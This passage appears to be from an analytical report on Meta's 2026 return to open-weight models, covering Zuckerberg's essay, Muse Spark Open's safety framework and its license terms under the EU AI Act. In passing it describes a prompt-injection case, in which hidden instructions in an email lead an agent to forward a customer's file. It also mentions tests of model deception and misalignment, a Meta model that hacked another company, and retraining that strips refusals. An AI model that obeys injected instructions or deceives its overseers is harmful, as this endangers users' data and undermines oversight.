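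The sentence can mean two things. If "keeping" a model means using it only inside the company, the warning is about secret systems that nobody outside can match or check, and it doesn't apply to a lab that sells access to its best model. If it means refusing to publish the weights, the warning applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, but also to Meta, which has withheld Muse Spark's weights since April. The first meaning fits the surrounding passage better, because that passage is about systems that other systems cannot check. On that reading, the essay contains no general argument against closed models, and Meta could withhold the weights of its own strongest models without contradicting it.

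His second complaint about other labs is that most of them build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, while Meta builds it for individuals. He says that whoever leads will tilt the balance of power. He also objects to labs that build their own values into their models, citing a leading model that would not help write a letter to parents because it considered standardized tests unethical. These are arguments for Meta's products, whether open or closed.

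His more practical argument for open weights concerns China. He expects open models to account for a large share of the world's AI use, and wants the United States and its allies to lead in them. He says American labs are at a disadvantage because they face more restrictions on training data. He would loosen those restrictions, keep the export controls on chips, and let Americans keep using Chinese open models. He argues that banning those models would leave people with worse AI and make the field more centralized. Siegler, in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, attributes the pressure behind this to Chinese models that had come close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost and that American cloud companies could host because their weights were public.

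In the same section Zuckerberg writes that labs copy one another's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had used fierce competition as a reason to give models away. His essay still supports opening good models to compete with China, but if a two-month lead is worth that much, Meta has a strong commercial reason to keep its best model closed for at least that long.

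Zuckerberg also defends distillation, in this case training on someone else's model, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation and Chinese open-weight models. Zuckerberg replies that all AI models derive from human knowledge and that learning from other models is how the open-source ecosystem works.

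Patience sees self-interest here, because Meta had just distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. But Meta owns both models, so a ban on copying from rivals would not have affected Glimmer. Meta would gain more from the freedom to learn from other companies' models and data. The principle also has a disadvantage for Meta, since it would let competitors train on the output they get from Muse Spark through its API.

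### What Meta promised

The essay's commitment to open models is one sentence long: now that Meta Superintelligence Labs is up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." Zuckerberg adds that Meta strongly supports open source, and he lists open-source models among the things it will deliver to billions of people. He does not mention Glimmer or Muse Spark 1.2. He also does not say how many models Meta will open, how strong they will be, what license they will have, or whether they will include its strongest, so Meta could keep this promise by steadily releasing models like Glimmer.

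He also gives Meta's independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Patience thinks the change was designed to make openness depend on an institutional process, so that customers need not rely on one executive's mood. The essay doesn't go that far, because it lets the directors judge whether a release is safe enough but doesn't require Meta to propose an open release.

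Alongside the essay, Meta said it would open the weights for "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). Patience quotes Wang as promising "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2" and says this wording leaves Meta room to hold something back. That version could be the same model with extra safety training, or a smaller and weaker one.

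Some reports dropped the qualification. Mugglehead's *Meta bets on open-weight AI with Muse Spark 1.2 and Glimmer launch* says that Meta "will open-source its most powerful artificial intelligence models", which presents a promise about one model as a general policy. The error is understandable, because Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market that day, and the company was promising to open some form of it. But Meta did not promise that the model would still be its best when the weights came out. By the time it published them as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks later, it had launched stronger closed models.

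### Return or correction

Many developers were pleased. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, wrote that Meta was releasing open-weight models again, and he preferred the new license to the "janky" Llama ones. Latent Space called Glimmer a small win for American open models. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described a return to the strategy that had once set Meta apart.

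Siegler thought the market had forced Meta to correct course. He accepted that Meta had needed time to rebuild, but found "some gaslighting" in the suggestion that it had never left open models behind. He thought Meta would probably have said little about openness if it had been leading, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had still been far ahead of everyone. He guessed that Meta would keep its next, stronger model closed and distill an open one from it. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI* also pointed out that Meta was most confident about openness when the models were small, and called Glimmer partly a "lobbying prop". Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors.

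Patience relied mainly on the speed of the change, arguing that a company that reverses itself within a working week is probably responding to something. But much of what Meta announced on 10 August must have been in preparation well before the closed launch on 5 August, because Meta had to train Glimmer, compress it and arrange for other companies' software to run it. Zuckerberg's newspaper article had appeared in July, and Siegler found that the essay repeated it word for word in many places. Axios had reported in April that Meta intended to resume open releases, and Meta itself had said then that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark. The decision to open Muse Spark 1.2 may have come late, or Meta may just have saved the news for the essay.

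The market explanation is more convincing if the pressure built gradually. Between April and August, Chinese open-weight models caught up with Meta's closed one, which made it less valuable to keep Muse Spark's weights secret and more valuable politically to offer an American alternative. These motives don't make Meta's return to open models insincere, since Zuckerberg also cited self-interest when he argued for them in 2024.

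Meta did not reconcile the promise with what Wang had said in May, when he called Muse Spark too risky to open. Muse Spark 1.2 was more capable than the one he meant. The only reason Zuckerberg gave in his essay for resuming open releases was that the new lab was up and running. That explains why Meta had more to publish but not why publishing it had become safer. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. The essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

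In August, Meta did not offer either of two arguments that could have made a reasonable safety case for opening Muse Spark 1.2. It could have argued that people could already download the slightly stronger Kimi K3, since it had used a similar comparison to justify releasing Glimmer. It could also have said that the open version of 1.2 would get extra safety training, as Muse Spark Open eventually did. Developers therefore had a promise about one model but no stated rule for predicting Meta's next decision.

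## Muse Spark Open and how it compares with other open models (October 2026)

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, 66 days after promising them in August. It had promised them within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images and audio, and can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large software project or several long novels. Meta built it mainly for coding and for long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

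Anyone with enough hardware could download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Everyone else could use the model through seven other companies, including Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI. Meta's custom license lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

Meta had also arranged for the most common programs for running models to support Muse Spark Open on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. It rewrote some of the routines that do the model's arithmetic. The most improved ran almost four times as fast as before, but on one AMD chip the whole model ran only 3 percent faster, because it spends most of its running time on other work. This preparation may explain part of the delay, and the extra safety training probably explains more.

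### Which Muse Spark it is

The lack of a version number in the name "Muse Spark Open" caused some confusion. By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer the newest Muse Spark. Meta had launched a closed successor on 2 September that performed better on coding and agent tasks, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). When Meta then released an open model and disclosed that the model had received extra safety training, many observers suspected that the training had "broken" it, as Lambert reports. Their suspicion assumed that the open model was made from the newest Muse Spark.

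The evidence points to version 1.2 instead. Wang had promised an open-weight version of that model in August. Meta's developers of PyTorch, software that many AI companies use to build and train models, announced the release in a post titled *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). They describe the open model as the August release with additional safety post-training. The picture file attached to Meta's announcement also has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its name.

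According to the same post, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which helps explain the mistake. A base model is the result of the long main training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to answer questions, operate tools and refuse harmful requests. If Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, then 1.2 and 1.3 also share a base and differ in their post-training. The observers were therefore right that the open model was closely related to 1.3, but probably wrong about how much the safety training had reduced its performance.

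Lambert puts that loss at one point on the Artificial Analysis index, if Meta started from 1.2. This is small compared with the three or four points, depending on the edition of the index, that Muse Spark gained between versions 1.1 and 1.2. Artificial Analysis last scored 1.2 at 57, so the open model would score about 56 if the testers have not changed the scale again. The gap between the open model and 1.3 is larger, but it also includes the improvements Meta made after August.

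A one-point loss on a broad average can affect some users much more than others. Few questions in a general index touch on dangerous subjects, so a model that refused far more questions about viruses would score almost the same as before, but a virologist might find it much less useful.

### What Meta requires before it publishes weights

In May, Wang said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release. In October, Meta said that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release." It called the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently a later version of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* it adopted in April. The April version describes how Meta must treat an open release, though the rules may have changed along with the name.

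The rules cover only what Meta calls "Frontier AI". Meta had decided that Glimmer fell outside this category, but it would have been hard to say the same of Muse Spark Open, because the category includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. A model also counts if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

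Meta first rates a model without its safeguards and at its most capable. With a closed model, this means giving it good tools and instructions and measuring how well it performs. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it must also train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. When Meta then tests the safeguards, it must assume that attackers can retrain the model as well as try to make it misbehave with prompts. Meta had not tested the first Muse Spark in this way.

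For hacking, the tests begin with simple puzzles, each with a single target and few defenses. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each puzzle. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and may not deploy it before also testing it on realistic attacks. A model can reach this threshold with a low success rate per attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the model has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^10 of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts, which is 75 percent when p is about 13 percent.

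The model keeps the high rating only if it also succeeds at a much harder task, such as breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Muse Spark 1.1 had already solved nearly all the Cybench puzzles, and version 1.2 was a stronger coder. Muse Spark Open's cyber rating therefore almost certainly depended on the realistic attacks, where version 1.1 had nearly always failed.

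Meta gives example figures, based on the BioTIER prompts, for the biology safeguards that a high-risk model needs. The model should refuse or answer harmlessly at least 80 percent of the time when someone simply asks, and at least 40 percent of the time when someone uses common tricks to get around its training. The standard for plain requests is far above the refusal rates Meta measured in April for two Chinese open-weight models, both below 22 percent. The standard for tricks is weak, since a model could comply with 60 percent of the dangerous requests made this way and still pass.

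Meta's example limits for loss of control are at least 40 percent on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, and at most 50 percent on a test it calls "Agent Misalignment". The second test appears to be the one with the fictional company's email. If so, the first Muse Spark would have narrowly met that limit, at 47.7 percent, and version 1.1 would have met it easily. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely however it deploys a model, so it sets no stricter limit for open weights. That view is debatable, because people who run the model themselves can give it more powers than Meta would and watch it less closely.

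### The problem of retraining

None of these example figures covers how a model must behave after an attacker retrains it. This is the hardest part of the problem, because a downloaded copy's only protection is in its weights.

Meta could meet its own standard by showing that the model would not contribute substantially to an attack, even after retraining. That would be surprising for chemical and biological weapons, given how Meta had rated the first Muse Spark, a weaker model. Meta could also meet the standard by showing that the new safety training survives an attempt to remove it. That would be a real advance, because researchers had cheaply stripped the safety training from Llama 2. Meta's statement that the model met the thresholds implies that it had one of these kinds of evidence, and outsiders need to know which in order to judge the decision.

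Meta could also point out that people could already download the stronger Kimi K3, but Meta's April rules made this argument weaker than it would have been under the 2025 rules. In April, Meta changed its main test from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", which it defined as being a material factor in the outcome. It also said it was concerned with outcomes people could not bring about using existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI." By that standard, another company's AI model does not count as an existing tool.

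The comparison may still have influenced the decision, because Meta also evaluates comparable models and considers the results. Some of the April changes were stricter, but others were more permissive. The instruction for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a critical one from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

Under the April rules, a release needs approval from either Wang, as chief AI officer, or Meta's director of alignment and risk. Wang, who had called Muse Spark unsuitable for publication in May, was thus in charge of the process that cleared a more capable version five months later. He may well have had good reasons, including one he lacked in May, the extra safety training.

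### What Meta reported, and why it advises guardrails

On release day, Meta published detailed safety results in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, and said that a full evaluation report would follow soon. It summarized the results as showing "strong safeguards across risk categories measured." A PyTorch post called the model "a top open source choice for safety", but Meta staff wrote the post, so this is also Meta's judgment.

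Whether Meta publishes its report before or after releasing the model matters more for Muse Spark Open than it did for the closed models. In April, Meta promised to publish a report in connection with each release and to update it promptly when it opened a closed model. The full report on the first Muse Spark came out 20 days after launch, when Meta could still have changed the product if a reader had found a serious gap in the report. If Meta publishes the report on Muse Spark Open after the release, and a reader finds such a gap, Meta can't change the copies that people have already made.

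The claim of strong safeguards is plausible for the model as Meta published it. Extra training in refusing harmful requests should make it refuse more of them, which will stop people who simply ask. It will do much less to stop people who are prepared to retrain the model. TorchTitan, Meta's software for training large models, supported Muse Spark Open from the day of its release, both for training on example answers and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Most people will use these methods for ordinary purposes, such as teaching the model a company's way of writing code, and many want open weights for that reason. But the same methods can remove refusals. Retraining a model of this size costs far more than retraining Llama 2 did, which will deter some people but not a well-funded group.

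Meta says in the model card, which Lambert quotes, that the extra training makes the model harder to misuse when it runs without other protection. Meta still recommends running it within a larger system, with guardrails suited to the use. A guardrail is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or checks its answers and actions before they take effect. Meta publishes one called LlamaFirewall, which screens incoming text and inspects the model's written reasoning for signs that someone has misled it.

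This advice is sensible even if the safety training works perfectly. A children's tutor and a hospital's research assistant should refuse different things, but Meta can train only one set of refusals into the weights. Agents also read web pages and emails from strangers, who may hide instructions in them, an attack known as prompt injection. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for a weapon, may well follow a hidden instruction to forward a customer's file to a new address, because that instruction doesn't look dangerous. A guardrail that checks the address against a list of those the company uses can stop it.

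Guardrails help businesses that want their own products to behave well, but they don't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person will leave the guardrails out.

### Its rank among open models

Meta presented Muse Spark Open as the best American open-weight model. Lambert places its performance above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all four of which are Chinese.

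The rivals ahead of Meta were already two to three months old. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Part of this lag came from Meta's delay in opening its model. Muse Spark 1.2 was three points behind Kimi K3 when Meta launched it as a closed model on 5 August, and nobody could download it until ten weeks later.

Second-tier models can still be very useful. In Lambert's view, open models became capable of running open-ended agents at about the level of GLM-5.2, and Muse Spark Open is above that level. Once several models can do a job, a company may choose among them for other reasons, such as where they come from, how well its software supports them or what their licenses allow. For companies that can't or won't use a Chinese model, it is more relevant to compare Muse Spark Open with the models they could get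 before.

Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would outrank the best Western one if Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, did not exist. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by about half. He writes that American open models had been "largely irrelevant" to customers who needed top performance and were now "behind but relevant."

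### The claim to be the best American open model

Meta called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date." AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own description, but the evidence in October supported it. Lambert, who criticized the license, also considered the model the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Reflection had announced Beam's scores but had not yet published its weights, and Lambert judged Meta's model the smarter one. Mistral had announced Large 4, with an index score of 38, but Mistral is a French company and had not yet published the model's weights either.

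Meta wrote "to date" in October, so its claim does not cover Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released in December. Determining whether Muse Spark Open is still the best American open-weight model would require results for both models on the same tests.

### Who can run it

For home use, Meta recommends two Apple Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips, which together have 1,024 gigabytes of memory. Stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, the model's 816 billion weights take up 816 gigabytes. That leaves about 200 gigabytes for the system and for the model's working record of the conversation, which grows with every token it processes. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 1,632 gigabytes, too much for the two Macs.

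Speed depends mainly on how fast a computer can read its memory. To produce a token, the model has to read all of its active weights, which at 8 bits means 42 gigabytes. An M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes, or 1,200 gigabytes, per second. Suppose each Mac holds half of the model's layers, and the Macs work in turn, one waiting while the other computes. The two together then take 42 / 1,200 of a second, or 35 milliseconds, to read the weights for one token, so they can't produce more than about 29 tokens per second. The same arithmetic for other levels of precision gives these limits:

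| Bits per weight | Memory for all weights | Mac Studios needed | Read for each token | Most tokens per second, Macs working in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 4 | 84 GB | 14 |
| 8 | 816 GB | 2 | 42 GB | 29 |
| 4 | 408 GB | 1 | 21 GB | 57 |

Macs can also split up each layer and read their shares at the same time. At 8 bits, the theoretical limit is then 57 tokens per second for two Macs and 114 for four, but having to exchange results many times for every token slows them down. AiSeek reports a figure from Apple of more than 36 tokens per second on four Macs. If the model ran at 8 bits, the Macs must have been sharing the work, because the limit for machines that work in turn is 29, and they reached about a third of the theoretical limit for four. If it ran at 16 bits, which four Macs have the memory for, the limit with shared work is 57, and they reached nearly two thirds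 of it.

Thirty tokens per second is faster than people read, so it is comfortable for conversation, but it is slow for an agent. The example job that cost $2.10 with Muse Spark 1.1 produced 200,000 tokens of reasoning and answers. Generating that many would take almost two hours at 29 tokens per second, or about an hour and a half at 36. The computers would also need time to process the million tokens of input. Meta reports that it ran realistic jobs entirely on Macs, including fixing bugs and adding features in an iPhone app for the social network Mastodon, and searching video footage frame by frame for the best moments. These demonstrations show that using the model as an agent on a Mac works for people who can leave a job running.

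Compressed versions of the model need less memory. *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, from Unsloth, a company that specializes in compressing models, includes a version at about 4 bits per weight. Such versions usually keep some weights at higher precision, so this one needs somewhat more than 408 gigabytes, but it could just about fit on a single Mac with 512 gigabytes. A server with eight of the leading AI chips of 2024, which had 80 gigabytes each, could also hold it, but not the 8-bit version. Glimmer lost little accuracy when compressed, but a much larger model with a different design may lose a different amount.

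Even when compressed, Muse Spark Open needs at least one top-end workstation, so most people who use it will rent access from hosting companies. These companies can also run it more efficiently than a single owner can, because a chip can read weights from memory once and use them for many customers' requests.

### The prospects for wide use

Lambert, writing two days after the release, saw good reasons to expect many users. In his analyses, Western open models regularly attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. Demand was also growing quickly. Agents based on open models had started to work well, hosting companies were expanding, and many businesses wanted a model they could control and train further. He thought Muse Spark Open was good enough to meet that demand.

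He thought the license was the most likely thing to limit the model's adoption, because companies would have to work out whether it allowed their use. He did not expect this to stop most of them. Licenses had not determined which models people adopted so far, and he predicted that many developers would ignore this one and that Meta would pursue only flagrant violations. That may be true of small developers, but a large company with a legal department is less likely to build a product on the hope that Meta won't enforce its terms, and large companies could most easily afford to run the model.

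Companies hosting Muse Spark Open also had to compete with Meta's own API. By October, developers who did not need the weights could pay Meta for Muse Spark 1.3, a newer and slightly stronger model with the same base. The hosting companies instead offered a choice of suppliers and a version that would not change. Customers with confidential data or a need for fine-tuning had a strong reason to choose the open model, but those who only wanted good code at a low price had much less reason to do so.

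On release day, seven companies offered the model through APIs, and it could be downloaded from four places. This suggests the industry expected customers, but not how many there were. Download counts, the usual measure of an open model's popularity, are also a poor guide for a model this large. A hosting company may download the weights once and serve thousands of people, while a single developer's automated tests may download them every night.

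## The Muse license and the EU's open-source exemption

Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open accepts the Muse Model License, a contract that Meta wrote for this release. Nine weeks earlier, Meta had released Muse Glimmer under the standard Apache license. Meta says the new license has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free, so others will need Meta's permission and may have to pay for it. The license also partly determines whether Meta qualifies for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Constantin argues that this exemption rewards companies for opening a weaker model and keeping their strongest closed.

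### What users agree to

Lambert found that the Muse license contains nearly all the restrictions he had criticized in other open-weight licenses over the years. The most visible one requires a company that builds a product on the model to use a label telling customers whose model it is. Lambert gives the wording as "Built with Muse", while Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, gives it as "Built with Muse Spark Open". Meta asked for a similar label with Llama, and Lambert says almost nobody complied.

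Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. Riley reports that it bans military uses and uses in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Llama's policy had much the same bans, though in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors. Such bans cannot stop someone who is planning an attack, and they mainly affect lawful organizations. An electricity company that wants the model to help write control software, for example, would need to find out whether the policy allows it.

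The least familiar terms concern the model's outputs, meaning the text and code it writes. According to Lambert, the license's conditions apply to these as well as to derivatives, meaning modified versions of the model. For example, Unsloth published a compressed version of the model under the same Muse Model License, and someone who fine-tunes that version would pass the license on again.

It is harder to tell how the license applies to the model's outputs. Suppose a company has Muse Spark Open write 100,000 worked solutions to programming problems and trains a small model on them. The small model contains none of Meta's weights, but on Lambert's reading the company may still have to attach the label Meta requires and follow the use policy. If the company publishes the small model, people who download it may have the same obligations. Lambert concludes that it is legally unclear whether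 developers can safely use Muse Spark Open to produce training data.

This is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg has said about distillation. In 2024 he gave the freedom to distill Llama as a reason for developers to choose it, and in August 2026 he defended the principle that people can learn from anything they can observe. Going by Lambert's summary, the Muse license doesn't forbid learning from the model, but that principle would also rule out conditions on the result.

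Nobody has tested the license in court, and courts have not decided whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. If it does not, the license binds people mainly as a contract, and Meta would find it harder to enforce against someone who got the weights, or a file of outputs, from a third party and never agreed to the license.

### The $20 million limit

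Published accounts agree that the license has a $20 million revenue limit, but disagree about which companies it covers and over what period revenue is counted. Lambert writes that companies deploying the model need a separate license from Meta if their whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Riley reports that the requirement covers only companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. In his account, developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing.

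The accounts differ on the period over which revenue is counted and the activity the limit covers. A limit of $20 million a month is $240 million a year, twelve times as high as Riley's. But it would apply to any large company that builds the model into a product, whereas Riley's lower limit would apply only to those that sell access to the model itself. Both limits are based on a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from the model, so a large cloud company would need Meta's agreement before earning anything from Muse Spark Open.

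The two readings lead to different answers for quite ordinary companies:

| Company | Yearly revenue | Lambert's reading | Riley's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the model into its own product | $3 million | Free | Free |
| Builds the model into its own product | $300 million | Separate license | Free |
| Sells hosted access to the model | $50 million | Free | Separate license |
| Sells hosted access to the model | $500 million | Separate license | Separate license |

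Riley's reading is more likely. It is more specific, explicitly separates hosting from embedding, and fits Meta's statement that many developers can use the model for free. It also fits the purpose Lambert himself gives for such limits, which is to let a developer negotiate a share of the revenue from companies that resell its model. A limit on hosting does that directly, while a limit on every large business would also affect banks and retailers that resell nothing. Lambert may have had another license in mind, since Moonshot AI's terms for its earlier Kimi K2 used a threshold of $20 million a month, though only to decide who had to display the model's name. A company near either limit would need to check how the license itself defines revenue and hosting rather than rely on a summary.

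### A researcher, a small firm and a reseller

A university researcher who wants to study how the model reasons has little to worry about. Lambert says the license permits internal research, and the researcher sells nothing. She can fine-tune the model and publish the result as long as she passes on the license. The one difficulty arises if she publishes a million of the model's answers for others to train on, because the conditions on outputs may go with them. A colleague who wants to release a model under Apache 2.0 would be wise not to train on that dataset. This problem would not arise if she had used Glimmer.

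A 20-person firm with $3 million in annual revenue might fine-tune Muse Spark Open to review building contracts and sell the software to architects. It would owe Meta no money under either reading. It would have to show the label and keep its customers within the use policy, which could matter if one of them designs military bases or power stations. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, advises having a lawyer check the intended use before development starts. For a firm this size, the legal review may be the largest cost the license imposes.

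Under Riley's reading, the firm can still sell its contract software without paying Meta once its revenue passes $20 million a year. But opening an API that lets customers send their own requests straight to the fine-tuned model would look much more like selling the model as a hosted service. Many AI products are hard to classify as one or the other, because a chat window with a short set of instructions behind it gives the customer most of what an API would. A firm planning such a product has a good reason to ask Meta first.

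The third case is a cloud company with $500 million in revenue that wants to sell access to the model by the token. It needs an agreement with Meta under both readings, and neither Riley nor Lambert reports what such an agreement costs. Providers' prices give a hint of the cost. Fernandez found that Together AI, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter all charged the same prices as one another for input, stored input and output, and these prices match those of Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 on Meta's own API.

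Hosts of open-weight models normally undercut one another, because they all sell the same thing and differ mainly in how cheaply they can run it. Identical prices matching Meta's could result from agreements in which Meta sets a price or takes a cut, or from each host copying Meta's price list in the first week. OpenRouter's prices are weak evidence either way, because it passes requests on to other hosts and mostly charges what they charge.

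### Llama, Glimmer and the open-source definition

As the hosting company Baseten points out, Meta doesn't use one license for all its models. The Llama licenses were also custom contracts, but their commercial limit applied to different companies. A company needed separate terms from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users. Meta counted those users in the month before it released the model, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million stayed within the license. In practice, the clause kept Llama from a handful of rivals, such as Google and Apple, unless Meta agreed, while a hosting company with a few thousand business customers was far below the limit.

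On Riley's reading, the Muse limit reverses this. Apple could build Muse Spark Open into a product without asking Meta, but a modest hosting company could not sell access to it. With Llama, Meta was trying to keep large competitors from getting its work for free, whereas now it is protecting a market in which it sells access itself. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access was not Meta's business model, although TechCrunch reported in March 2025, citing a court filing, that Meta was already taking a share of revenue from companies that hosted Llama. The new license turns those private deals into a condition for every host above a certain size.

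Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license has none of these terms. It requires only that people who pass the model on keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed.

| | Llama 4 license | Apache 2.0 (Glimmer) | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate terms | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Nobody | Large hosts (Riley) or all large businesses (Lambert) |
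| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse" or similar |
| Use policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions on models trained on outputs | Name must begin with "Llama" | None | Label and other terms may apply |

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires a license to let everyone use the work for any purpose. Its definition rules out discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavor. The Muse license violates both rules because its revenue limit treats large companies differently from small ones and its ban on military use excludes a field. Such restrictions are disqualifying even when most people would approve of their purpose. Fernandez notes that the license is not among those the initiative recognizes.

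Since October 2024 the initiative has also had a definition for AI. It requires the same freedoms and, as quoted by the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". A release of weights alone does not meet the data requirement, whatever its license. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls Glimmer open source in its headline, but as Amanda Brock of OpenUK pointed out, only its license fully qualifies. Muse Spark Open satisfies neither the freedoms nor the data requirement, and Meta accurately calls it an open-weight model.

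### Whether the terms are worth it to Meta

Lambert objects to the license on practical grounds. Meta is trying to win back developers who left when Llama faded, and he thinks complex, non-standard terms are an unnecessary risk. A developer choosing between two models of similar quality can understand an Apache or MIT license quickly, because lawyers have known them for decades. The Muse license needs a lawyer's review, and even a lawyer can't answer some questions about outputs with confidence. Some competing Chinese models have simpler terms.

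These terms put off careful companies that read contracts, even if nobody enforces them much. Lambert expects Meta to be lenient, but Meta gains little from a term it never enforces. If almost everybody leaves off a required label, the requirement still burdens the few who comply.

This reply also treats the terms alike, though some would be much easier for Meta to enforce than others. Meta can't find out whether a company trained a private model on Muse's answers, and it is unlikely to sue a start-up over a missing label. It could more easily enforce terms on hosts, because they advertise the models they offer, only a few dozen are of any size, and several do other business with Meta. Nebius, the Dutch company that offers Muse Spark Open in Europe, has commitments from Meta worth up to $27 billion, according to Constantin. A company in that position will sign whatever agreement the license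 requires.

The stronger reply is that revenue from hosts can pay for open models. A host that runs an Apache-licensed model keeps everything it earns and contributes nothing to training the next one. If the developer gets a share, it has a reason to keep publishing models. Suppose a host charged $2.10 for the earlier example job, as Meta did, and Meta took a fifth. Meta would earn 42 cents on a job it didn't have to run. Other developers of open models, including Moonshot AI, have adopted similar terms.

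A share of hosts' revenue could decide whether a young company that depends on its models can afford to keep releasing them, but it can't make much difference to Meta. Hosts would have to sell $5 billion worth of access to Muse Spark Open in a year for a one-fifth share to bring in $1 billion, and Zuckerberg had decided at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or more on AI. The limit on hosting is worth more to Meta as protection for its own API. Without it, hosts could offer a model closely related to Meta's paid ones for only what it costs to run, and Meta would have to cut its price or lose customers. Protecting the API is a reasonable business motive for restricting an open model, but it doesn't pay for the model's release.

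Meta could have protected its API with a license that limited only large-scale hosting and otherwise followed Apache 2.0. Researchers and product builders would then not have had to work out what the license allows. Of the terms Lambert lists, the conditions on outputs seem the hardest to justify, since they create the most doubt and Meta could hardly ever enforce them.

### What the AI Act waives

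The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, those that can do many different tasks. Article 53 gives every company that offers one in the EU four duties:

- keep technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to do so;
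- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases a model under a "free and open-source licence" and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The reasoning is that outsiders can examine an open model themselves, so the developer need not write separate reports for them. The other two duties remain, because nobody can tell from the published weights what the developer trained on. Under another article, the same developers need not appoint a representative in the EU, though Meta could do so easily because it has a large Irish subsidiary.

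The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. Their developers must meet every obligation in Article 53, however open the license. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

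Constantin bases her argument on that cut-off. She first made it on 2 September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, when Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights, pointing out that the exemption stops where frontier models begin. In October, when Meta opened an older model and kept Muse Wonder closed, she wrote that the Act's exemption is built around this split. A company can avoid some paperwork by opening a weaker model, but not by opening its strongest one.

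This is a fair account of the Act's design, but the exemption would reward Meta only if Muse Spark Open qualified for it. To qualify, the model must fall outside the systemic-risk category and have a license that counts as free and open.

### The training threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate this figure. Processing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it reaches the threshold when

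D = 10^25 / (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^13,

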